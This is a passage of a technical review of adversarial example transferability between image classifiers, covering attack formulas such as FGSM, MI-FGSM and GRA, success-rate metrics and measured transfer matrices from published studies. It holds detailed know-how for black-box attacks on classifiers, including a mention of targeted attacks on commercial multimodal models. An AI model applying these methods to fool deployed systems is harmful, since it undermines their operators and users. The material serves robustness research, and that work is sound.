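# Measured transfer rates of adversarial examples across architectures, datasets and training methods

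## What is a transfer rate, and how is it computed?

An image altered to fool one image classifier can also fool others, an effect called adversarial transferability. The transfer rate is the share of such altered images that a second classifier gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in 2013, and published rates now range from under 5% to nearly 100%. The rates vary partly because of the networks and partly because of how much each study let the images change, which attack it used and how it counted successes.

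### Classifiers and datasets

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to score every label on a fixed list, and it predicts the label with the highest score. Most classifiers in transfer studies are one of two kinds of neural network. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as VGG, ResNet and Inception, pass small filters across the picture. Vision transformers (ViTs) split the picture into patches and relate them to one another.

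Most measurements use one of three public image collections.

- MNIST holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9, as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, worked with 50,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its sister set CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.
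- ImageNet, in the version that classifiers usually train on, holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Its validation set has 50,000 images.

How serious an error is depends on how many classes a dataset has and how distinct they are. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few, highly distinct classes, while an attack on ImageNet may only make a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. That mistake counts as one error, just as confusing two very different classes does.

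### The perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), caps the change to any value. The altered image $x^{adv}$ must satisfy $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original and the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any value. Some papers give the budget on the 0–255 scale and others on a scale from 0 to 1, where a budget of 16 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063.

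Usual budgets differ by dataset. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) uses 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.062 (about 16/255) for ImageNet. MNIST studies often allow 0.25 or 0.3 (about 64/255 or 77/255). Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by noting that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that a budget above 0.5 is uninformative, because an attacker can then fool every classifier by turning any image a uniform grey.

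### Source model, target model and attacker

An attacker usually needs the network's gradient to find a damaging perturbation within the budget. The gradient is a list of how fast the network's error grows as each pixel value rises, and computing it requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the weights of the same model the attack is tested on.

Operators of commercial classifiers rarely release the weights. An attacker can instead rely on transfer, computing the adversarial example on another network that does the same job and submitting it to the classifier they want to fool. The network that supplies the gradient is the source model (also called the surrogate or substitute), and the network under test is the target model (or victim). If no suitable source exists, the attacker can train one by sending chosen inputs to the target and using the labels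 it returns as training data, as Papernot and colleagues describe. The transfer rate estimates how often the attack will work on a system whose internals the attacker has never seen.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must make the model predict the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

### The basic attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes the image once:

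$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $J(x,y)$ is the loss, which grows as the source model becomes more wrong about $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values is $\nabla_x J$. Taking the sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

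The formula comes from approximating the loss as linear near $x$. Under this approximation, the loss increases most when each pixel value changes by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these changes together shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, $n$ is 268,203.

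A real network's loss curves, so one long step can miss. The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\right)\right\}$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the steps and α is the step size. The clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the 0–255 range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and used 20 steps for a budget ε of 16. Many later papers fix the number of steps $T$ and set α to ε/T, so the steps together cannot exceed the budget.

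Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that clipping then becomes necessary, because the random start uses up part of the budget and nothing limits the step size. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8. The steps add up to 14, so the perturbation could exceed the budget without clipping.

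Attacks tuned so closely to the source can fit its peculiarities. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting, where a model learns its training data too exactly to cope with new data. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, carries earlier gradients forward:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

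Here $d_t$ is the gradient of the source's loss at the current image $x_t$. The running total $g$ starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of it is kept at the next step. Setting μ = 0 reduces the method to I-FGSM, while μ = 1 adds up all the gradients so far. The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and dividing by it keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from outweighing the others.

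For a targeted attack, each method replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

### Four ways to count

An image made with any of these formulas may fail to fool even the source model, and classifiers also get some clean images wrong. Researchers therefore have to choose which images to include in the calculation, and their choices differ across published studies.

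In an invented example, the target classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the source also classifies 750 of those 800 correctly. After the attack, the source misclassifies 720 of the 750. The target misclassifies 300 of the 750, including 290 of the 720 that the source misclassifies. Across all 1,000 images, the target misclassifies 510.

| Measure | Counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
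| All-images error | 510 target errors after the attack | all 1,000 images | 51.0% |
| Both-correct rate | 300 target errors after the attack | 750 images that both models first classified correctly | 40.0% |
| Fooled-source rate | 290 target errors after the attack | 720 of those 750 that also fooled the source | 40.3% |
| Accuracy drop | 800 correct before, 490 after | all 1,000 images | 31.0 points |

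**All-images error**, the simplest measure, is the share of all adversarial examples that the target mislabels. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) define the attack success rate this way in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, also includes attacks that failed on the source in its denominator. The measure's weakness is that it counts errors on images the target misclassified even before the attack. In the invented example, 210 of the 510 errors are on the 250 images that at least one model initially misclassified, and the target had already misclassified 200 of those 250.

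**The both-correct rate** removes such images beforehand. Mahmood and colleagues write the rate from source model $i$ to target model $j$ as

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[C_j\left(A_{C_i}(x_k,y_k)\right) \ne y_k\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of images that both classifiers label correctly, $A_{C_i}(x_k,y_k)$ is the adversarial example computed on classifier $C_i$ from image $x_k$, and the bracket counts 1 if $C_j$ mislabels it and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues reach the same result by choosing their images first: they drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their models classify correctly. On a set like that, the all-images error and the both-correct rate are the same number.

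**The fooled-source rate** is Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls it the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular metric. Unlike the invented example, the survey's definition does not require the target to have classified the clean image correctly, so Q can include images that the target misclassifies even without the perturbation.

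**The accuracy drop** is how far the target's accuracy falls under attack. It equals the all-images error minus the clean error, here 51.0 minus 20.0, or 31.0 points. Many papers report only the accuracies before and after the attack. For example, Mądry and colleagues report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy, at a budget of 8/255. That is a drop of 23.1 points and an all-images error of 35.8%.

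The counting method can change which attack looks best. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) counted transfer in two ways for the same kind of experiment. They attacked one Inception v3 network on ImageNet and tested the images on a second Inception v3 with a different random initialisation, using 1,000 images per experiment and a budget of 16/255. Their iterative least-likely-class attack changes the image step by step towards the label to which the source assigns the lowest probability, but any wrong label counts as a success in the rates below.

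| Attack | Source error, all images | Target error, all images | Fooled-source rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

FGSM and I-FGSM have equal transfer rates across all images, but FGSM's rate is ten points higher among images that fooled the source. The source still classified about a third of the FGSM images correctly, and the fooled-source rate excludes these, so the images that remain were probably easier to attack. The least-likely-class attack's rate instead falls, from 32% across all images to 13% among those that fooled the source. An ordinary Inception v3 in the same paper misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images, so errors that occur without any attack can explain most of the 32%.

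Kurakin and colleagues link the fooled-source rate to an attacker who tests each image on the source and submits only those that fool it, and the all-images error to one who alters every available image to cause as many mistakes as possible. The both-correct rate is the cleanest of the four for comparing models of unequal accuracy, since neither the target's existing errors nor the attack's failures on the source affect which images it includes. *TREND* (2020) argues against raw counts because a more accurate source has more correctly classified images to attack, so it produces more adversarial examples whether or not they transfer well.

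Two smaller choices, the error measure and the sample size, also affect the result. ImageNet papers sometimes report top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) made adversarial examples from 10,000 random images by attacking Inception v4 with a single-step method at 16/256, then tested them on Inception v3. The error over all images was 43.8% by top-1 and 18.7% by top-5. A rate near 40% measured on 1,000 images, a common sample size in ImageNet studies, has a 95% margin of error of about three points either way.

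### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix lists the transfer rates for a group of models, with one row per source and one column per target. Dong and colleagues measured the rates below, in percent, using untargeted MI-FGSM with ten steps, a budget of 16/255 and μ = 1 on their 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
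|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 65.6 | 99.9 | 54.9 | 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 99.5 | 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 98.5 |

Each row shows how well one model serves as a source, and each column shows how easily one model is fooled as a target. Inception v3 is a weak source and an easily fooled target. Excluding the diagonal, its examples fool the other three networks 44% of the time on average, while examples from those three fool it 63% of the time.

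The matrix is therefore not symmetric: 48.8% of examples transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, and 65.6% transfer from v4 to v3. The first rate depends on how useful Inception v3's gradients are for attacking Inception v4 and on how much perturbation Inception v4 tolerates. The second depends on the same factors with the models swapped. The gap can be wide when only one model is adversarially trained. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples from an ordinary one, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those from the adversarially trained one. The gap can also be wide between different architectures. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues measured 23.8% from ResNet-50 to the transformer ViT-B-16 and 44.0% in the other direction. They used only images that both models classify correctly, so unequal clean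 accuracy cannot explain the difference. It could in a matrix that counts errors on all images, because each target's errors on clean images raise every rate in its column.

In most transfer matrices, the diagonal holds white-box results, where source and target are the same network. If the matrix includes only examples that fooled the source, these entries are 100% by definition. Kurakin and colleagues include all images, and their diagonal entries for FGSM range from 62% to 70%. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mahmood and colleagues trained a second copy of each model to act as the source, so their diagonal measures transfer between separate networks.

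Layouts also vary. Tramèr and colleagues put sources in the columns and targets in the rows. In the paper by Mahmood and colleagues, sources are in the rows according to the caption but in the columns according to one sentence of the text. The percentages discussed next in the text match the caption.

Some authors reduce a matrix to one score per model. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) gives each model a "transmissibility" for its rates as a source and a "receivability" for its rates as a target. Both are Euclidean norms, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared rates. Rates of 30% and 40% would give a score of 50. The score rises with every model added to the matrix, so it can only be used to rank models within one study.

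A high transfer rate can still come from either a good source or a weak target. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) tries to separate the two, arguing that a measure of transfer should show how useful a source is regardless of the target's robustness. Instead of fixing the perturbation budget, it measures how much each image has to change before the target misclassifies it, and a source can then be judged by the size of that change.

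## How do budget, iterations and choice of attack change the rate?

A larger perturbation budget raised the transfer rate of every attack in the sweeps described below. More iterations raise the rate only up to a point, after which some attacks transfer less well. The choice of attack can change the rate more than tenfold. With the same source model, budget and number of steps, one attack fools a vision transformer on 7.5% of images and another on 90.6%.

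### The perturbation budget

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran the widest sweep in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark with 30 transfer attacks. They computed untargeted adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images and averaged the success rate over 17 target models. They varied the budget from 0.01 to 0.08 (about 2.5/255 to 20/255) and set the step size to a tenth of the budget.

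Success rose with the budget for every attack. Most of the curves are nearly parallel, so an extra 0.01 of budget adds about as much to a weak attack's success rate as to a strong one's. The budget therefore has little effect on how these attacks rank.

Four attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) have steeper curves, doing far better than the others at large budgets and losing more at small ones. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that these four weaken the features of the true class or strengthen those of other classes, which takes larger pixel changes than the irregular noise most attacks use to raise the loss. In their example, an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.01 changed the label of a photograph of a dam to "groyne", a similar-looking barrier. The four attacks failed at 0.01, but at 0.04 they drew the target model's attention away from the dam. With still larger budgets, IAA changed the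 label to "jellyfish" and then "bubble", and bubble-like shapes became visible in the image. A single photograph is not enough to establish the explanation.

The 17-model average also combines different kinds of target. Three of the targets are adversarially trained, and examples from ordinary networks rarely fool them. Another is the source ResNet-50 itself, so an attack that always fools its source gets 5.9 percentage points of its average without any transfer.

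In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for attacks between two Inception v3 networks. The number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. With FGSM, 56% or 58% of the images that fooled the source also fooled the target at 16/255, depending on the direction, so the rate must have been below 50% at 8/255. The iterative attacks also went from 10 steps to 20, which could have contributed to the rise, but FGSM showed the same rise with a single step at both budgets.

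A large budget can also hide differences between attacks. In *SoK*, a critical review of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) computed adversarial examples on four source networks together. They report that almost all attacks on ordinary models have success rates close to 100% when the budget is large enough. When they halved the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the success rate could fall below 60%.

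### One step or many

The finding that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones goes back to Kurakin and colleagues, who concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model. They tested two copies of Inception v3, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4, which gives twelve source-target pairs. Among images that fooled the source, single-step FGSM transferred better than iterative I-FGSM in every pair, averaging 54% against 39%. Over all images, FGSM still led in every pair, but the averages were closer, at 51% and 46%. Its smallest lead was one percentage point, between the two ordinary Inception v3 copies.

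Their I-FGSM was unusually weak, however. It made the source model misclassify only 73% to 79% of images, while later versions come close to 100%. A February 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues tests the finding with a stronger version. They attacked a ResNet-50 using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Every attack in the table below except FGSM took ten steps of 1.6/255. The rates are all-images errors, in percent. The seven ordinary targets are VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception v3 and four networks built wholly or partly from transformer layers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

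| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven ordinary targets | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 54.6 | 41.9 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
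| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 60.9 |

Switching from FGSM to I-FGSM doubles the error on the source but lowers it on all seven ordinary targets, so the 2016 finding holds for plain I-FGSM. The advice to prefer single-step attacks does not hold, because MI-FGSM, which only adds momentum to I-FGSM, beats FGSM on all seven. Wang and colleagues tested 26 iterative attacks that, like MI-FGSM, change how the gradient is computed or used, and 23 of them have a higher average error than FGSM on these targets.

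FGSM examples computed on ResNet-50 also fool VGG-16 more often than they fool ResNet-50 itself. VGG-16's errors on clean images may explain part of this. The ResNet-50 may also be unusually resistant. Wang and colleagues recommend the torchvision library's newer ResNet weights, which are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation.

### Overfitting to the source model

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's particular weights. This would explain I-FGSM's high success rate on the source and low success rate elsewhere. Two networks trained for the same task share some of the directions in which their loss rises, while other directions depend on one network's weights. FGSM takes a single step, so it cannot follow the finer curves of the source's loss, but I-FGSM follows them closely. I-FGSM also keeps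 changing the image after the source's prediction has changed, because the loss can still increase. Each pixel value can change only within a fixed limit, so adjusting it to suit only the source can undo a change that would have worked on other networks too.

The stronger attacks in the table are designed to keep the shared directions and discard the rest. MI-FGSM, for example, keeps a running total of gradients, so directions that recur at every step build up and those that keep reversing cancel out.

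DIM (diverse inputs method) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. This discourages perturbations that work only at one exact alignment with the source model's filters. Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with and without DIM, which isolates the effect of the resizing and padding. Adding DIM raised the average transfer rate over ordinary targets from 34.3% to 50.9%.

VMI-FGSM samples points around the current image. It defines the gradient variance as the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself:

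$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla J(x',y)\right] - \nabla J(x,y)$$

Here $x'$ is a random point near $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such points. The attack adds $V(x)$ to the gradient at $x$ before updating the momentum. In Wang and colleagues' form, the two gradients at $x$ cancel, leaving the neighbourhood average. A feature of the loss that disappears a few pixel values away contributes little to that average.

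GRA, the gradient relevance attack, also corrects the gradient using the average gradient at nearby points. When the sign of a pixel's gradient flips from one step to the next, a decay indicator reduces that pixel's influence. GRA fools the source model slightly less often than I-FGSM (97.5% against 99.6%), but it raises the transfer rate from 36.5% to 84.6% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 46.3% on ViT.

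These gains require more computing time. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) varied the number of nearby points for several attacks, including VMI-FGSM and GRA. Success rose steeply up to about 15 points per step, and GRA improved further beyond that. The paper uses 20 as a compromise between success and time. At 20 points per step, a ten-step attack needs at least 200 gradient computations, compared with 10 for I-FGSM.

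OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines many transformations with random perturbations and averages the results. Its transfer rate is at least 90% on all seven ordinary targets. A low I-FGSM rate between two networks therefore does not show that the target is safe from stronger attacks computed on the same source.

Attackers can also combine methods. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of attacks at a budget of 0.03, and most pairs did better than either attack alone. Pairs that included SIA, an attack that cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently, averaged 75.1% over the 17 targets. The best pair combined SIA with an attack on several source networks at once and reached 78.5%.

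### Errors that the attack did not cause

The last column of the table, for the adversarially trained target, hardly changes. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ by almost 15 points on average across the ordinary targets but by less than one point on this one. Its error stays between 38% and 51% across the untargeted attacks Wang and colleagues compared, except for OPS at 60.9% and DRA, which fine-tunes the source model first, at 70.8%.

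Much of that error probably occurs without any attack, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The lowest figure in the comparison, 38.4%, is a rough upper limit on the target's clean error, since a perturbation is unlikely to correct more mistakes than it causes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Zheng and colleagues used as a transfer target misclassifies 36.0% of clean ImageNet validation images. If the target in the 2026 comparison has a similar clean error, I-FGSM adds only about four points, and about nine tenths of the 39.7% is not due to transfer.

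This estimate depends on the model, since other adversarially trained networks in *BlackboxBench* misclassify between 24% and 57% of clean images. The targeted attacks in the 2026 comparison nevertheless support the same conclusion, and ordinary mistakes almost never count as successes for them. Apart from OPS, which reaches 45.2%, every targeted attack that Wang and colleagues tested succeeds on this target model at most 0.3% of the time. Several of the same attacks succeed on VGG-16 more than 80% of the time.

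GRA's 49.7% rate is ten percentage points higher than I-FGSM's on the same target and images, so the target's errors on clean images cannot explain the difference. But those errors do make 49.7% a misleading measure of how often GRA changes a correct prediction.

### How many iterations

In their second sweep, Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks for 10, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations, keeping the budget at 0.03 and the step size at 1/255. They used the same source and 17 targets as before. Eight steps of 1/255 can reach the budget of 0.03, so the later iterations mostly adjust the perturbation within that limit.

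| Type of attack | Success from 10 to 400 iterations |
|---|---|
| Attacks that transform the input, target internal features or alter the source model | Close to their best at 50, then level |
| Some attacks that change the optimisation without relying on momentum | Close to their best at 50, then level |
| Momentum attacks: MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM and CWA | Best at 10, then lower |

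Momentum therefore protects against overfitting at ten steps but not in longer runs. The MI-FGSM formula suggests why. With a decay factor of 1, the running total weights all past gradients equally. If the gradients mostly agree, the newest one makes up about a tenth of the total after 10 steps and a fiftieth after 50. The attack then keeps moving in an old direction even when the current gradient points elsewhere.

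Zheng and colleagues call this overaccumulation and tested two remedies at 50 iterations. For MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, they changed the step size. For CWA, which uses several step sizes, they reset the momentum to zero every few iterations. Both remedies restored the success rate to about its 10-iteration level or higher. The resets are better evidence that momentum causes the decline, because changing the step size also changes how closely an attack follows the source model.

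*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found a similar pattern when attacking networks that classify video and sound together. I-FGSM's transfer fell as iterations increased. Momentum reduced the decline, but after enough iterations MI-FGSM's transfer also fell. Transforming the input gave a further but limited improvement.

Extra iterations help more when each one adds new information. An attack that randomly transforms the image at every step is less likely to overfit to the source model's response to one exact version of it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) applies the same idea to source models. Its attack brings in more varied source models as it runs, and transfer improves with the number of iterations.

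Targeted attacks also need more iterations, since they have to move the image to one chosen label. Wang and colleagues used 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack on six commercial models that process both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, with no further gain at 400 or 500.

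### Running time

Comparing attacks at equal iterations can favour slow ones, because one iteration of a complex attack may take many times longer than one iteration of I-FGSM. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about success within the time available, not how many iterations it takes. They tested this with eleven attacks built on I-FGSM, using 100 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly. The source models were DenseNet-121, Inception v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 together, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

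Most targeted attacks against DenseNet-201 improved when run for 100 iterations instead of the customary 40. In a second test, each attack had 30 minutes for every batch of five images, or ten hours for the full set on one graphics card.

Giving the attacks equal time instead of equal iterations reversed one of the rankings. At equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient using neighbouring regions of the image. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better at equal time. Its success rate rose from below 20% at 40 iterations to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix-FGSM, an attack that mixes in parts of other images, needed for 40 iterations. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, gained less, rising from about 75% to about 85%.

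With 100 images, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. The rise in MIDI-FGSM's success is far larger than that, but small differences between the leading attacks are less certain, even though all used the same images.

Differences between the experiments may explain why Suya and colleagues found gains from longer runs while momentum attacks declined in *BlackboxBench*. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on four source models, with a step size of 0.4/255 instead of 1/255, and MIDI-FGSM also transforms its input. In their untargeted test on an adversarially trained Inception v3, SMIMI-FGSM's success peaked at about ten iterations and then fell, which agrees with *BlackboxBench*.

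An attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find that peak. Suya and colleagues found no signal in the source models that worked in both tests. The attacks fooled the sources on nearly every image almost at once, long before success on the target stopped rising, so stopping then would have missed much of the possible gain. Waiting for the source loss to settle worked no better. In the targeted test, the source loss was still improving after success on DenseNet-201 had levelled off, at around 500 to 750 seconds. In the test on the adversarially trained network, it kept improving long after success on the target had begun to fall.

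## How often does an attack on one ImageNet classifier fool another?

Average transfer rates between different ImageNet classifiers range from about 80% in a 2016 study of five networks to about 15% in a 2022 study of 69 networks. The perturbations in the 2016 study were about three times as large, which probably explains much of the gap.

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the larger study. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) is the smaller one and was the first at ImageNet scale. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues), which covered 18 networks, came between them.

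| Study | Networks | Ordered pairs | Images | Size of change (0–255 scale) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 100 | about 23 on average, no cap | 80% on average |
| Su and colleagues | 18 | 306 | 1,000 | cap of about 26, 51 or 77 | near 100% within some families, often much lower outside |
| Hwang and colleagues | 69 | 4,692 | 5,000 | cap of 8 | about 15% on average |

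The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of networks. The amount of computation grows more slowly at first, because each source model's adversarial examples can be reused on every target. For 69 networks, 5,000 images and 50 attack steps, the attacks take about 17 million gradient computations. Testing the results on the other networks takes about 23 million predictions, each of which needs less computation than a gradient. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 architectures with and without adversarial training, but it still tests only selected pairs because testing all 72 × 72 would take too much computation.

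### Five networks and large perturbations

Liu and colleagues used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They drew 100 images that all five networks classify correctly. Their main untargeted attack minimises

$$-\log\left(1 - p_y(x^{adv})\right)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the source model gives to the correct label. It takes 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each pixel value using past gradients.

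The attack has no perturbation budget. Instead, a higher learning rate produces a larger change, which the paper measures as the root mean square deviation (RMSD):

$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{adv}-x_i\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixel values in the image. At a learning rate of 4, the RMSD was about 23. The RMSD cannot exceed the largest change to any pixel value, so an attack with a budget of 16/255 has an RMSD of at most 16.

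The table gives the transfer rates in percent. The last row shows how often each network misclassified the same 100 images with random Gaussian noise (RMSD 23.6) added.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
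| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
| Random noise | 17 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 33 |

The 20 rates off the diagonal average 80%, while noise of the same size causes errors 23% of the time. Most of the transfer therefore depends on the direction of the change, but noise of this size would cause some errors without any attack. GoogLeNet is the network most sensitive to noise and also the easiest target. With only 100 images, differences of a few points between the rates are uncertain.

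Transfer rates were much lower when the attack made smaller changes to the images. At a learning rate of 0.125, the RMSD was between 1.2 and 1.6. The attack still fooled its source model on every image, but the transfer rates fell to between 0% and 16%. They averaged 8%, compared with 80% when the same attack made larger changes to the same images on the same networks.

The size of the perturbation also affects whether related networks share more adversarial examples. With large perturbations, examples from one ResNet fooled the other ResNets 81% of the time and the two unrelated networks 83% of the time. With small perturbations, the averages were 11.5% and 4.7%. Apparently, a large enough perturbation works on almost any of these networks, and similarity between source and target matters more when the perturbation is small.

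A larger change to a single image does not always make it more likely to fool another network. Liu and colleagues moved one image step by step along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's prediction. Four separate ranges of distortion fooled ResNet-152, with correct predictions between them. The steady rise in transfer with the budget appears in averages over many images.

The 80% average falls to 58% when measured by top-5 error. In targeted attacks of about the same size, the target model predicted the attacker's chosen label on at most 4% of images. Examples made by attacking four networks at once transferred much better to a fifth. Untargeted examples with an RMSD of about 17 fooled it on 94% to 100% of images, and targeted examples with an RMSD of about 30 produced the chosen label on 11% to 46%.

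Two networks fooled by the same adversarial example predict the same wrong label more often than chance would suggest. Among VGG-16 examples that fooled both networks in a pair, the two agreed in 13% to 40% of cases, although each ImageNet image has 999 possible wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation for transfer. They found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, which by itself would suggest little transfer. They then mapped each network's predictions on a plane through one image of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each network labelled the image correctly only in a central region, and the borders of these regions nearly coincided. For all five networks, the border was closer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

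Farther from the original image, the networks' labels differed. No network predicted more than 21 different labels across its plane, so a targeted attack that moves in one fixed direction will usually fail to produce its chosen label. A map of one image can illustrate how transfer might work but cannot show how common this pattern is.

### Eighteen networks in seven families

Su and colleagues compared AlexNet, NASNet and several versions each of VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, leaving out those that the source model misclassified. For I-FGSM, they limited the perturbation to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 26/255, 51/255 and 77/255), all well above the usual 16/255.

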